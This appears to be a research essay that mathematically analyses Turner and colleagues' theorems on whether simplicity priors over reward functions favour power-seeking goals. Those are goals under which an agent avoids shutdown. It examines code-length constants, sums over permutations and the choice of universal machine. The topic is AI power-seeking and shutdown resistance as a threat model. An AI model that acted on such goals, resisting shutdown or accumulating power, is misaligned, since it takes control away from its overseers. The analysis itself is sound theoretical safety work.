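The checking takes a finite number of steps. A world with eight states has 40,320 permutations and, with three actions in each state, 6,561 policies. Turner and colleagues also prove that each entry in a visit distribution is a ratio of two polynomials in the discount rate γ, so a program can compare two distributions exactly instead of testing one value of γ after another. The search could be extremely slow in a large world, but running time doesn't affect code length, and the search code is the same for every world.

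The flaw is that the search code needs an MDP to search. If the program has to print φR without any input, it must contain a description of the MDP, and those bits count towards K(φ).

The commenter ofer pressed this point in an exchange with Rohin Shah, a co-author of the 2021 paper. Someone had asked whether Turner's later results, on a broader class of environments, would "go out the window" under a Kolmogorov prior. Shah replied that the numbers would change but the conclusion would probably be similar, because for every goal that doesn't seek power there would be N that do, each needing at most a small constant number of extra bits. ofer first objected that specifying which of the N goals is meant also takes bits, which cancel the gain from having N of them. Shah agreed and added a term of order log N to the number of extra bits, but still thought the conclusion was similar. Power-seeking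 would provably be at most a little less probable than the alternative, and Shah thought it was probably more likely than the proof could show.

ofer then turned to the "small constant" itself. The program has to contain a representation of the entire MDP, so the number has no upper limit. Even for a very simple MDP, ofer wrote, the program needs "way more than 100 bits" to hold both the MDP and the logic that checks permutations. On this accounting, the proof can't guarantee the PS goals even 2^(−100) of the probability of the NPS goals they came from. ofer added that their actual probability might happen to be larger, but that the proof sketch doesn't show it.

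Shah answered, "Yes, good point. I retract the original claim."

Turner resisted the objection for longer in that thread, replying that the discussion wasn't about MDPs and that the argument pointed at something useful "even if takes some more bits". But in a correction to the theorem, Turner fully accepts the objection. If the bits in a program's input weren't counted, you could compute any string without adding bits by giving it to a program that prints its input.

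Shah retracted the claim about a small constant, and Turner withdrew the claim that c is the same for every world. The inequality still holds as long as c includes whatever it takes to specify φ. Turner concludes that the bound is weaker in more complex environments, and leaves open whether the large number of permutations could make up for this.

### What the constant contains

You can check ofer's estimate on a small world. (The figures here don't come from Turner or ofer.) In a deterministic world with eight states and three actions, the transition table has 24 entries. Each entry specifies one of eight next states, which takes 3 bits, so the table takes 72 bits. The search program must also specify which state the agent is in and which two actions to compare, which takes about 6 more bits. That leaves 22 of the 100 bits, less than three characters of text, for the program's instructions.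 It would be hard to fit code that generates permutations, works out policies and compares visit distributions into that space. If transitions are random, the table also needs a list of probabilities for each entry.

But K(φ) is the length of the *shortest* description of φ, and in such a small world there are shorter descriptions than a search for φ. Eight states have 764 involutions, counting the one that moves nothing. A program can number them in a standard order and pick one out with 10 bits. It doesn't need to contain the number of states, because it can count the rewards in R. It doesn't use the transition table either, so 10 bits would be enough however complicated the world's dynamics were.

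If φ only has to swap two states, you need even fewer bits. For shutdown under average reward, φ only has to swap *off* with some other state in which the agent can stay.

| States | Bits for a transition table with three actions | Bits to pick any involution | Bits to pick a swap of two states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 72 | 10 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 30,000 | about 4,300 | 19 |
| 1,000,000 | 60 million | about 9.2 million | 39 |

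So Turner's warning about complex environments needs some qualification. Only the complexity of φ matters, and φ can be very simple even in a very complicated world.

In an irregular world, φ may have to match up hundreds of states one by one. If this takes 4,300 bits, the lower bound on P(PS) is roughly 10^(−1,300), which is too small to be useful. The search can then take fewer bits if the world has compact rules. For example, if a 500-bit program generates the transition table of a game with 1,000 states, the search takes 500 bits plus the search code, instead of 4,300.

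Regular worlds allow a third kind of description. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent can move around three similar rooms, and its state consists of a room number and a position in the room. "Exchange room 1 and room 2" relabels two thirds of the states, and the instruction stays the same length however large the rooms are. They argue that their theorem about destinations applies to many structured environments because those environments are regular in this way. If so, φ will often have a short description in the worlds where the theorem is easiest to apply.

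The O(1) term is harder to estimate. It covers the code that runs the original program, collects its output and reorders the rewards. Turner doesn't estimate the length of this code, and the 15 bits in the list of questions are only an illustration. In the eight-state world, specifying an arbitrary involution would already take 10 of those bits, leaving 5 for everything else. No ordinary programming language could fit the remaining code into 5 bits, although you could design a universal machine that does.

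### When programs get the world for free

You can make c independent of the world by supplying the world to every program. Replace K(R) with the conditional code length K(R|M), where M describes the MDP, the agent's current state and the two actions under comparison. The search code can now read M from its input instead of carrying its own copy, so

K(φR|M) ≤ K(R|M) + c′,

where c′ is the length of the code that searches for φ and rearranges the rewards. That code is the same for every M. The rest of the proof goes through as before, for a prior that gives each goal the weight 2^(−K(R|M)). Turner's objection about free inputs doesn't apply, because NPS goals get the same input as PS goals and neither class gets a discount that the other lacks.

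*Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013) uses the same accounting to measure how hard a problem is for an agent. The sequence of actions that solves a problem can look complicated written out, even when the problem is intuitively easy. A program given the environment as input can work out the sequence with at most about K(t) further bits, where t is the number of steps.

Whether it is fair to count bits in this way depends on what the prior is supposed to describe. When a programmer writes a score function inside a finished game, the code can already refer to every room and ending by name. The programmer doesn't have to rewrite the map for each score function, so the map's bits shouldn't count toward the complexity of any of them. The same is true of an agent that already has a detailed model of the world and whose goal is a short piece of code that refers to parts of that model.

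A program that relies on a description of the world is incomplete if we want to know how probable a reward function is before the machine has that description. The same search code also finds a different φ in a different world, so across worlds it is a recipe for making reward functions rather than one fixed reward function. If the prior is over goals that an agent takes from one environment to the next, c′ isn't the right quantity.

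A bound proved for the conditional prior also doesn't necessarily hold for the original one, because conditioning on M can shorten the descriptions of some goals by nearly the full length of M's description and leave others unchanged. With a 72-bit transition table, the relative weights of two goals could shift by a factor of up to about 5 × 10^21.

### Changing the sign of every reward

For shutdown, multiplying each reward by −1 instead of moving the rewards around gives a constant that doesn't depend on the world, even if no program is given the world as an input. The argument is short, but neither Turner nor ofer makes it.

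Suppose the closed-off action leads to *off* and leaves the agent nothing else to choose. If R is an NPS goal, shutting down earns strictly more under R than any policy that carries on. Change the sign of every reward, and shutting down earns strictly *less* than any policy that carries on. So −R is a PS goal. Different goals have different negatives, and the code that changes the signs doesn't need to know anything about the states, the actions or the number of rooms. The rest of Turner's proof then gives

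P(PS) ≥ 2^(−d) × P(NPS),

where d is the length of an instruction to run a program and change the sign of every number it prints. If the rewards have to be whole numbers from 0 to 255, you can subtract each one from 255 instead, since adding the same amount to every reward never changes which action is best.

This argument needs no symmetry in the world, and it works at every discount rate. In the hallway example with γ = 0.5 and the rewards 0, −1, −10, −100 and −1,000, shutting down was strictly better in 70 of the 120 permutations. After the signs are changed, all 70 favour carrying on and 20 of the other 50 still do, so carrying on is better in 90 of the 120 permutations of the new rewards. The argument also covers the version of Pac-Man in which a ghost moves at random, where no suitable permutation exists. So for shutdown, Turner's original claim about an environment-independent constant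 was right, though the proof sketch didn't establish it.

Changing the signs fails when the closed-off action leaves the agent with a choice. Suppose going left leads to two places where the agent can stay, worth 1 and −5, and every place on the right is worth 0. Going left is best because the agent can stay at the place worth 1. After you change the signs, the two places are worth −1 and 5, so going left is still best. For decisions like this, you need a permutation, which requires the bits for φ.

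*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) makes an argument of the same form about human preferences. It models a person's behaviour as the output of a planner, a procedure that turns a reward function into actions. For any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour, it states that a different planner with the opposite reward function fits too, and that this second pair has comparable complexity if the programming language is "reasonable". In the shutdown argument, the planner is always optimal, so reversing the sign of the reward function changes what the agent does. In both cases, a preference for simplicity can do little to favour a goal over its opposite, because the opposite takes only a few more bits to write.

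### How much the bound adds

Any single computable power-seeking (PS) goal gives a positive lower bound on P(PS), even without Turner's theorem. One such goal assigns 1 to room A and 0 to everything else. If the goal's code length is k, its weight is 2^(−k), and dividing by a total of at most 1 can't make that smaller, so P(PS) ≥ 2^(−k). This bound needs no permutation and no assumption about ties. Turner presents the theorem as showing that power-seeking gets a real share of the prior, but doesn't compare it with this bound.

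Writing down one simple power-seeking goal can also give a higher bound than Turner's search construction. If the goal takes 40 bits, its probability is at least 9 × 10^(−13). The search construction, with ofer's figure of 100 bits, guarantees only 8 × 10^(−31), which is about 10^18 times smaller. A program for a goal that rewards only room A also does much less than one that contains a whole MDP and searches through its permutations. After the correction, Turner's original argument therefore probably gives the weaker bound.

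The theorem gives a better bound than the single-goal floor when c is small compared with k, which can happen in large worlds. In a world with a million states, it can take about 20 bits just to specify the state that gets the reward, which lowers the single-goal floor by a factor of a million. The number of bits needed to change signs stays the same. More importantly, the theorem covers every NPS goal, so it can limit the ratio of P(PS) to P(NPS) in a way that a floor from one goal can't. Even if a whole family of short goals favours shutdown, each has a PS partner at most c bits longer, so the family can't push the ratio below 2^(−c).

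However, you can also run the argument backwards. The relabelling φ undoes itself, so it turns each of the PS partners back into an NPS goal, again at a cost of at most c bits. Therefore

P(NPS) ≥ 2^(−c) × P(φ(NPS)),

where φ(NPS) is the set of PS goals that you get by relabelling the NPS goals. If c = 15, each NPS goal can be up to 32,768 times as probable as its partner, or its partner can be up to 32,768 times as probable as the NPS goal. If the theorem is evidence that a simplicity prior gives real weight to goals that favour staying on, then the reversed inequality is evidence, with the same constant, that the prior gives real weight to goals that favour shutdown whenever their partners have real weight.

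The theorem compares all the NPS goals with their partners, but the reversed inequality leaves out every PS goal that isn't a partner, like the two hug goals in the candy example. If most of the power-seeking probability belongs to goals like those, P(PS) could be far larger than P(NPS), and we couldn't tell from either inequality. In a world with many options, the PS goals that a single relabelling leaves without a partner can greatly outnumber the ones it pairs.

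## Whether many permutations add up

Turner's correction to the theorem left open one way that PS goals could still have substantial probability. A world usually has a great many permutations that turn an NPS goal into a PS goal, and surely not all of them are complex. Each one adds to the probability of the PS goals, and Turner had guessed that the total might be "a significant chunk".

A world with 1,000 states has about 4 × 10^2,567 permutations, and in the worlds that the theorems cover, at least half of them turn any given goal into a PS goal or a tie. But fewer than 2^100 of these permutations can have a code length under 100 bits, so only a tiny share are simple. For the rest, ofer's objection to Shah applies: naming one of N permutations takes log₂ N bits, which cancels the gain from having N of them.

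The objection is right about the gain, but if there are N goals and each is N times less probable than the original, together they are as probable as the original. The bits needed to specify a permutation therefore cancel out of the total, so the total does not depend on how complicated the permutation is.

### Adding up the programs

Neither Turner nor ofer works out the sum, but it takes only a few lines. Build a program from three parts:

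- a fixed header of h bits;
- any program p that prints an NPS goal R;
- an index that picks one permutation of the states.

The header runs p and counts the rewards in the table that p prints to get n, the number of states. It then reads the next log₂(n!) bits, rounded up, as the index of a permutation, rearranges the table accordingly and prints the result. The machine can tell where the index ends because n determines its length. The header is the same for every world because it doesn't need a map of the world.

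Rounding up adds less than one bit, so each index has a weight of more than 1/(2 × n!). Now suppose that for every NPS goal, at least a fraction ρ of the n! permutations produce a PS goal. Each program p then has at least ρ × n! indices that work, and the programs built from them have a total weight of at least ρ × 2^(−h−1) times the weight of p. Adding this up over every program that prints an NPS goal gives

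m(PS) ≥ ρ × 2^(−h−1) × m(NPS),

where m is the coin-toss prior before rescaling. Rescaling multiplies both sides by the same number, so the inequality also holds for the probabilities. For the shortest-program prior, the coding theorem costs another constant factor.

In the candy example, a goal can be written as a list of three rewards, one for each outcome. There are six permutations, so the index takes 3 bits. Four of the six make waiting best, so ρ = 2/3. By the formula, the probability of PS goals is therefore at least (1/3) · 2^(−h) times that of NPS goals. The exact factor is 1/2 rather than 1/3, because four of the eight possible indices correspond to permutations that make waiting best, and two correspond to no permutation.

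A header of 60 bits would leave a guarantee of about 3 × 10^(−19). Since 60 bits is less than eight characters of text, a header that does everything required would probably be longer. So Turner's way out removes the environment from the constant, as long as ρ doesn't shrink, but it doesn't produce a significant chunk of probability.

The candy example also shows that some permutations are simple, as Turner claimed. Moving every reward one place along the list, and the last one to the front, always takes the highest reward away from candy. This permutation needs no index and less code than the full sum, so here it gives a better bound on its own than all six permutations together.

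### What the sum can do that one permutation can't

Turner's theorem needs a world with the right symmetry because a single permutation has to work for every NPS goal. The sum can use different permutations for each NPS goal, so it needs only a reasonable number of PS goals in each NPS goal's orbit, not a symmetric world.

In the hallway example with the lopsided rewards, shutting down was best in 70 of the 120 permutations and carrying on was best in 50, so ρ is 5/12 for goals in this orbit. The guarantee is lower than for candy, but by less than half, so it matters little that most of the orbit favours shutdown.

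The sum also covers decisions for which changing the sign of every reward fails. Suppose going left leads to two places where the agent can stay and going right leads to four. If a single place on the left has the highest reward, a random permutation of the six rewards moves it to the right with probability 2/3. If both places on the left share the highest reward, there are 15 equally likely pairs of places for the two top rewards. Both are on the right in 6 of these pairs, both are on the left in 1, and the other 8 have one on each side, which is a tie. The value of ρ that holds for every NPS goal is therefore 2/5 rather than 2/3.

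### When most permutations produce ties

Ties can make ρ far smaller than this. Imagine a world with 1,000 states in which the agent can stay only in *off* and two rooms, and the other 997 states are corridors. Under average reward, the corridors don't count. The goal that gives 1 to *off* and 0 to everything else is NPS, and a permutation can move the 1 to any of the 1,000 states equally easily. Moving it to either room makes a PS goal, leaving it on *off* keeps the NPS goal, and moving it to a corridor makes a tie. So ρ is 2/1,000, a penalty of about 9 bits. With a million states, the penalty is about 19 bits.

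This makes the bound depend on the size of the world again. Permuting only the three places where the agent can stay would avoid the loss, but the program would then have to specify which places those are, which was the flaw in Turner's original constant.

Turner's quantitative result does not address this problem. *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* gives a scaling law that is an earlier form of the n-to-one result. Under this law, the larger set of options is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of the permuted versions of every reward function, but "optimal" includes ties. In the world of corridors, carrying on is optimal for 999 of the 1,000 versions but strictly better for only two.

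Turner conjectured that a strict version holds for almost all reward functions. If rewards can be any real numbers, reward functions with repeated values are negligible exceptions. A simplicity prior gives these exceptions much of its weight because a very short program can produce, for example, a table of zeros with a single 1.

However, ties can also add to the probability of the PS goals. All the members of an orbit have the same fraction of permutations that lead to PS goals, whether they are NPS, PS or ties themselves. The sum therefore works for the whole orbit:

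m(PS goals in the orbit) ≥ ρ × 2^(−h−1) × m(the whole orbit).

If the 1,000 goals with a single 1 are all equally probable, the orbit is 1,000 times as probable as the NPS goal. Multiplying by ρ = 2/1,000 leaves twice the probability of the NPS goal, so the ties fully make up for the loss. The ties don't help much if the prior favours the goal that rewards *off* over the other 999, which is when a guarantee would be most useful.

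### A limit on any sum of this kind

A shorter header or a more efficient way of numbering permutations would improve the constant, but there is a limit. However the permutations are encoded, if the machine can tell where each instruction ends, the weights of all the instructions add up to at most 1, by the Kraft inequality. So combining these instructions with a program for R gives all the permuted versions of R together at most the weight of that program.

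Adding up permutations can't show that power-seeking (PS) goals are more probable than non-power-seeking (NPS) goals, however many options power brings. It can only show that the probability of PS goals is at least some fraction of the probability of NPS goals. That fraction is always below 1 because the permutation that moves nothing turns an NPS goal back into itself, and because a program needs some bits to signal that an instruction to permute is coming.

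The limit applies only to the proof. PS goals may well be more probable than NPS goals under some simplicity prior, but showing this requires facts about which goals have short programs.

Many permutations can also lead to the same goal, but the gain is again smaller than it looks. With 1,000 states, the index of a permutation takes 8,530 bits, and 999! permutations move a single 1 from *off* to room A. *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (Banerjee, 2026) gives the relation behind the coding theorem, which is that k programs of length n with the same output imply a program of about n − log₂ k bits for that output. Since log₂(999!) is about 8,519, the 999! programs together are equivalent to one program with an index of about 11 bits. Naming one of the 1,000 states directly takes 10 bits.

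Something similar holds for a whole class of goals. *Sets Have Simple Members* (Epstein and Levin, 2011) compares the total probability of a finite set with that of its simplest member. In bits, the two differ by at most the information the set contains about the halting problem, up to logarithmic terms. The halting problem is the question of which programs eventually stop, which no algorithm can answer in general. Epstein and Levin call sets with a lot of this information "exotic" and argue that there is no way to generate one.

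A short program can list the PS goals of a small world with whole-number rewards from 0 to 255, so they aren't exotic. If their total probability is 2^(−30), at least one of them must have a code length not far above 30 bits. The total could still come from 1,024 goals of 40 bits each, since the logarithmic terms can account for a gap of 10 bits, though not a gap of a thousand. Complex PS goals, however many there are, therefore can't give the class a large probability if it has no simple members. Looking for one PS goal with a short code gives you most of the information that a sum over permutations could.

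Two later papers by Banerjee on symmetry and algorithmic probability also suggest that describing things through their symmetries doesn't make them much more probable, though neither deals with agents or their goals. *Orbits as Strong Models* (2026) accounts for relabelling in the same way as Turner's proof, where relabelling a string lengthens its description by at most the code length of the relabelling plus a constant. *A Geometric Coding Theorem* uses relabellings in place of programs, naming a string by a relabelling of all bit strings that leaves only that string where it was. The weights of all the programs for such relabellings add up to the string's ordinary coin-toss probability, up to a constant factor, provided that a program can construct a suitable relabelling for every string.

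### Priors that treat all permutations alike

Extra options do translate into extra probability under a block uniform prior. Such a prior makes every member of an orbit equally probable, so counting the members gives a probability. The term comes from optimisation theory, where *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) uses it to explain the "no free lunch" theorems. No search method does better than any other on average exactly when the prior is block uniform.

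The table compares the two for versions of the candy example with more treats, using only goals with a single highest reward. The last column assumes a 60-bit header.

| Treats available after waiting | PS to NPS odds, block uniform prior | Guaranteed ratio of PS to NPS, simplicity prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 2.2 × 10^(−19) |
| 2 | 2 to 1 | 2.9 × 10^(−19) |
| 10 | 10 to 1 | 3.9 × 10^(−19) |
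| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 to 1 | 4.3 × 10^(−19) |

Increasing the number of treats from one to a million multiplies the odds in the middle column by a million but only doubles the guarantee in the last column. The largest possible ratio, which you get by running the sum from PS goals to NPS goals, rises much more than the guarantee, from about 5 × 10^18 to about 2 × 10^24. More options therefore allow PS goals to be far more probable under a simplicity prior, but don't guarantee that they are.

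Everitt and colleagues prove that a simplicity prior can't be block uniform once there are enough points. Their proof uses functions that are 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. With N points there are N such functions, and by the Kraft inequality at most N/2 programs have log₂ N − 1 bits or fewer, so at least one of the functions needs more bits than that. But the function with its 1 at the first point on the list has a program whose length doesn't grow with N. The two functions are permutations of each other, yet when N is large enough, the one with the shorter program is much more probable.

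Everitt and colleagues also find a limit on how uneven the prior can be. The prior gives each of these functions a probability of at least a constant times 1/N, where the constant doesn't depend on N. This is the same kind of guarantee as the sum over permutations, and it has the same weakness. They warn that the constant may be very small. In a related theorem about search methods, the constant is around 2^(−100) for a method that takes 100 bits to describe. They consider that result "mainly of theoretical importance", a description that also fits the sum over permutations.

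A problem with block uniform priors is that their results depend on how finely you divide the world into states. If the candy comes in a million wrappers and each wrapper is a separate state, a block uniform prior favours candy over chocolate and the hug by 500,000 to one. A commenter on Turner's scaling law objected that the argument assumes roughly equal detail everywhere in the model, and Turner agreed.

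Simplicity priors are sensitive to how easily a program can refer to each state. Suppose a goal rewards one treat, and its program names that treat by its position on a list, using the Elias gamma code, a standard self-delimiting code for whole numbers. Position 1 takes 1 bit, positions 2 and 3 take 3 bits each, positions 4 to 7 take 5 bits each, and so on. If candy is first on the list, the goal that rewards it has a weight of 1/2, and the goals that reward the other treats have a combined weight of less than 1/2, even if there are a million of them. If candy is instead last on that list of a million and one, the other goals, which favour waiting, are together more probable than the candy goal by about 550 billion to one.

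## How the choice of universal machine changes the answer

The order of the treats on a list is part of the language that describes the goals, so moving candy from the top to the bottom means switching to a different universal machine. This can change the answer even when the list has only three treats.

### Renumbering three outcomes

In a toy language, every goal gives a reward of 1 to one of three outcomes and 0 to the other two, and its program is the number of the rewarded outcome in Elias gamma code. Outcome 1 has the program 1, outcome 2 has 010 and outcome 3 has 011, so the weights are 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8. Dividing each weight by the total, 3/4, gives probabilities of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

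If candy is outcome 1, taking it is best with probability 2/3. If candy is outcome 3, that probability falls to 1/6, and waiting is best with probability 5/6. The world and the possible goals are the same in both cases, and only the numbering differs. If every outcome had a two-bit name instead, waiting would be twice as likely to be best as taking the candy.

The toy language isn't universal because it can describe only three goals, but a small addition makes it universal. None of its programs starts with 00, so the machine can treat 00 as a signal to run the rest of the program on an ordinary universal machine. Programs that start with 00 have a total weight of at most 1/4. Whatever they print, the probability that taking the candy is best is above 1/2 if candy is outcome 1 and below 3/8 if candy is outcome 3.

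### A machine built around one goal

A universal machine can be far more lopsided than this. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller (2010) takes a string of a million coin tosses, which an ordinary machine would print with probability about 2^(−1,000,000). Müller defines a new machine that prints this string if its program is a single 0. If the program starts with 1, the new machine runs the rest of it on the ordinary machine. The new machine is still universal, and it prints the string with probability above 1/2.

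The choice of machine has the same effect on priors over goals. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) proves that catastrophic goals can pass an idealised alignment test, but not how likely this is. Winter Cross, its first author, explains in *When Is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?* (2026) that the choice of machine can make this probability arbitrarily large or small under a simplicity prior, which seems the obvious way to calculate it.

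To see why, pick any goal g and a whole number n, and let U be an ordinary universal machine. The redesigned machine reads its program one bit at a time:

- if it finds a 1 among the first n bits, it stops reading and prints g;
- if the first n bits are all 0, it runs U on the rest of the program.

The programs 1, 01, 001 and so on, up to n − 1 zeros followed by a 1, all print g. Their weights add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 2^(−n), which is 1 − 2^(−n). Rescaling can only raise g's share. The machine is universal because it can run any program for U once n zeros are added to the front.

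| Zeros needed to reach U | Probability of g, at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 87.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% |
| 20 | 99.9999% |

These figures are for the coin-toss prior. Under the shortest-program prior, g has a one-bit program, so its weight is 1/2, while all the other goals together have a weight of at most 2^(−n). With ten zeros, g has a probability of at least 99.8%.

The argument works for any computable goal g. The ten-zero machine gives a probability of at least 99.9% to power-seeking (PS) goals if g rewards only room A, to non-power-seeking (NPS) goals if g rewards only *off*, and to ties if g gives 0 to everything.

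The invariance theorem permits all this, because ten bits is a constant.

### Why the lower bound still holds

Turner's theorem applies to every universal machine, including one built to favor shutdown. Suppose g rewards only *off* and n is 10. PS goals then have a probability of at most 1/1,024, and NPS goals have a probability of at least 1,023/1,024. The theorem requires P(PS) ≥ 2^(−c) × P(NPS), so on this machine 2^c must be at least 1,023, which makes c at least about 10 bits.

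Those bits come from the code that Turner's proof puts in front of each program for R. On the redesigned machine, a program that starts with anything but ten zeros just prints g, so the extra code has to begin with ten zeros. It also has to contain a description of the redesigned machine, because the program it receives may be the single bit 1, which U wouldn't interpret as g. The result is roughly

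c = n + K(φ) + K(g) + K(n) + O(1),

with all the code lengths on the right measured on U. As n grows, the guarantee shrinks at least as fast as the probability it has to stay below.

The extra bits are part of the O(1) term in Turner's original formula. That term depends on the machine, and you can choose a machine that makes it as large as you like, so the theorem gives no positive lower bound on P(PS) that holds for all simplicity priors. A number like 2^(−15) is meaningful only for a particular machine.

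If g is a PS goal instead, c grows by the same n bits, although PS goals now have nearly all the probability. A large c therefore isn't evidence that power-seeking is improbable.

### Pairing each machine with a relabelled copy

If you can choose a machine that favours shutdown, you can also choose a closely related one that favours staying on. This follows from the swap in Turner's proof, though neither Turner nor Müller draws this conclusion.

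Let φ be the relabelling from that proof. For any universal machine U, define a machine φU that runs U and applies φ to the reward table that U prints. If U prints something other than a reward table for this world, φU prints it unchanged. A program makes φU print R exactly when it makes U print φR, because applying φ twice restores the original. So φU is universal, and it gives R the probability that U gives φR.

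Now suppose that NPS goals are more probable than PS goals on U. Then

P(PS on φU) ≥ P(NPS on U) > P(PS on U) ≥ P(NPS on φU).

The first inequality holds because φ turns every NPS goal into a PS goal, so the PS goals on φU have at least as much total probability as the NPS goals on U. The last inequality holds because each NPS goal on φU has the same probability as its PS partner on U, and different NPS goals have different partners.

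So PS goals are at least as probable as NPS goals on at least one of the two machines. If T is the probability of a tie on that machine, its P(PS) is at least (1 − T)/2. For example, if U is the ten-zero machine that almost always prints "reward only *off*", and φ swaps *off* with room A, then φU almost always prints "reward only room A".

Both machines can favour PS goals, although they can't both favour NPS goals. In the toy language, if the hug is outcome 1 and φ swaps candy with chocolate, waiting has probability 5/6 on both machines because the swap doesn't affect the hug.

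The claim that most universal machines favour power-seeking has no meaning without a probability distribution over the machines, because there are infinitely many of them. You can also modify any universal machine so that the goal that rewards only *off* has a very short program.

The pairing works for shutdown even in a world with no suitable φ, because the second machine can run U and flip the sign of every reward instead.

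### Priors that relabelling leaves unchanged

Someone who sees no reason to prefer U to φU can use a machine that combines both. The first bit of the program determines whether the machine runs U or φU on the rest. If a program that starts with 0 prints R, then changing its first bit to 1 makes it print φR, and vice versa. R and φR therefore have equal code lengths and equal probabilities.

A prior with this symmetry gives each goal the same probability as its partner, so Turner's bound holds with c = 0 and P(PS) ≥ P(NPS).

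A symmetry based on relabelling can't force the opposite conclusion in the candy example, because no one-to-one relabelling can turn the four goals that favour waiting into the two that favour candy.

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, use the first-bit trick for a different purpose. They start from Legg–Hutter intelligence, which sums an agent's expected reward over every computable environment, giving more weight to environments with shorter programs. They allow negative rewards and pair each environment with a copy in which every reward has the opposite sign. They then modify a universal machine so that every program must start with a one-bit keyword, either POS or NEG. NEG reverses the sign of every reward, so an environment and its copy have the same code length.

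On such a machine, an agent that ignores its rewards scores exactly zero. If an agent that always repeats one action earns a lot in some environment, it loses just as much in the equally weighted copy. Alexander and Hutter argue that the convention of writing rewards as positive numbers and punishments as negative ones is a bias, and that a program should state which convention it uses. In an exercise, they extend the method to permutations of the agent's actions and observations.

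Their result concerns environments, and they don't discuss shutdown or the probability of an agent's goals. But if you require the same symmetry of a prior over goals, PS goals are at least as probable as NPS goals in every shutdown decision where *off* leaves nothing else to choose. This requirement is reasonable for someone who claims to know nothing about the agent, but much less so for someone thinking about designers, who are more likely to reward a robot for making coffee than to punish it for doing so.

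Symmetry also leaves most of the original question open, because it doesn't limit the probability of ties. Suppose U is the ten-zero machine built around the goal that gives 0 to everything. Neither relabelling nor changing signs affects that goal, so ties still have a probability of at least 99.9% on the symmetric machine, and P(PS) is at most 0.1%. If U is instead built around the goal that rewards only room B, and φ swaps *off* with room A, the prior is also symmetric, but P(PS) is at least 99.9%.

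A stronger requirement would be symmetry under every permutation of the states. For a single world with 1,000 states, a universal machine can meet this requirement by reading 8,530 extra bits that choose a permutation at random. In that world, counting the members of each orbit would give the true odds between PS and NPS goals. But 8,530 bits is a constant only because the number of states is fixed. Everitt and colleagues' result about block uniform priors implies that no universal machine can treat all states alike in worlds of every size.

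### Whether experience corrects a bad choice

For some purposes, the choice of machine hardly matters in the long run. If you use a simplicity prior to predict a sequence of bits that some program generates, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's code length, so a badly chosen machine causes a limited number of extra mistakes.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter show that agents such as AIXI don't have this protection. They start from the fact that mixing a universal prior with extra weight on any one computable environment gives another universal prior. For example, a universal prior can put 99.9% of its weight on a world where the agent's first action determines whether it gets the maximum reward forever or nothing forever.

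With a "dogmatic prior", the choice of universal machine can make AIXI follow any computable policy. This prior puts a large share of its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. While the agent complies, it sees exactly what it would see in the normal environment, so it never gets evidence against the threat. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent keeps following the policy as long as its expected reward from doing so, under the original prior, stays above a threshold ε. For a threshold of 1/1,000, the new machine needs only 10 extra bits to run programs written for the original one.

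Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent with a lifetime of m steps. Every program begins with m extra bits that scramble the agent's actions, so all actions have the same expected reward and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. They apply similar constructions to Legg–Hutter intelligence and find that, on a suitable machine, an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. They conclude that AIXI is a theory relative to the choice of machine.

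The choice of universal machine is a bigger problem for a prior over goals than for AIXI. AIXI makes observations, and an agent that explored more would eventually learn that the threat was empty. In the power-seeking question, we draw one goal from the prior and ask whether an agent with that goal would seek power. We get no data after the draw that could correct the prior.

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* similarly contrasts asteroids with AI. A long record of years without a major impact can outweigh people's initial beliefs about asteroid risk. AI catastrophe has no comparable record, so people who start with different assumptions can continue to assign it different probabilities.

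### Looking for a natural machine

The machine built around one goal is obviously contrived, and a rule that excluded it would help. Leike and Hutter say that their own bad machines should count as unnatural, and ask what other properties a good machine should have. They consider requiring short translators in both directions between the chosen machine and a reference machine, but point out that somebody then has to choose the reference machine.

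Even with an agreed reference machine, the odds between PS and NPS goals would stay similar across machines only if the translators were implausibly short. If each translator is at most b bits long, switching machines can multiply the weight of one class by up to 2^b and divide the weight of the other by as much, which changes the odds by a factor of up to 2^(2b). When b is 10, that factor is about a million. To keep the odds within a factor of ten, neither translator could be longer than one bit.

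Müller tries to avoid choosing a reference machine by giving little weight to machines that are hard for other machines to imitate. An ordinary machine needs about a million extra bits to imitate the one built around a million coin tosses, while that machine needs only one extra bit to imitate an ordinary one. The method works well in this case, but much less well for machines built around goals. "Reward only *off*" may take 20 bits to describe, so a machine built around it isn't much harder to imitate than an ordinary one.

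Müller turns the idea into a random walk between universal machines. After a universal machine reads a random bit, it behaves like a different machine. If that machine is also universal, the walk moves to it and repeats the step with another random bit. When only one of the two possible bits leads to a universal machine, the walk always takes that bit. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each machine would be a natural weight for that machine.

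A random walk among all universal machines doesn't settle into a stable distribution. Müller constructs an endless series of machines in which the walk moves from the i-th to the next with probability 1 − 2^(−i). Once it reaches the first machine, it has at least a 28% chance of following the series forever. The walk does settle within certain restricted families of machines, but then one has to choose a family instead of a machine.

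A successful version of this method could have settled the comparison between PS and NPS goals. Müller proves that if a family of machines has a stable pattern and contains the relabelled copy of each of its machines, then a string and its relabelled version are equally probable. Applied to φ and reward tables, this gives the symmetry that makes P(PS) at least as large as P(NPS). However, Müller also proves that if a family has a stable pattern but lacks some of these copies, relabelling all its machines gives another family that works just as well, so the method gives no reason to prefer either family.

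Müller thinks every attempt to find a natural machine will fail because a string describes something only under some convention for reading it, and switching conventions has the same effect as permuting the machine's outputs. In the toy language, "outcome 1" can mean candy or the hug, and no fact about computation determines which. This is a strong objection to deriving a probability of power-seeking from simplicity alone. Müller's theorems cover only the random walk, but I know of no property of machines that would avoid this problem without also fixing what the outputs mean.

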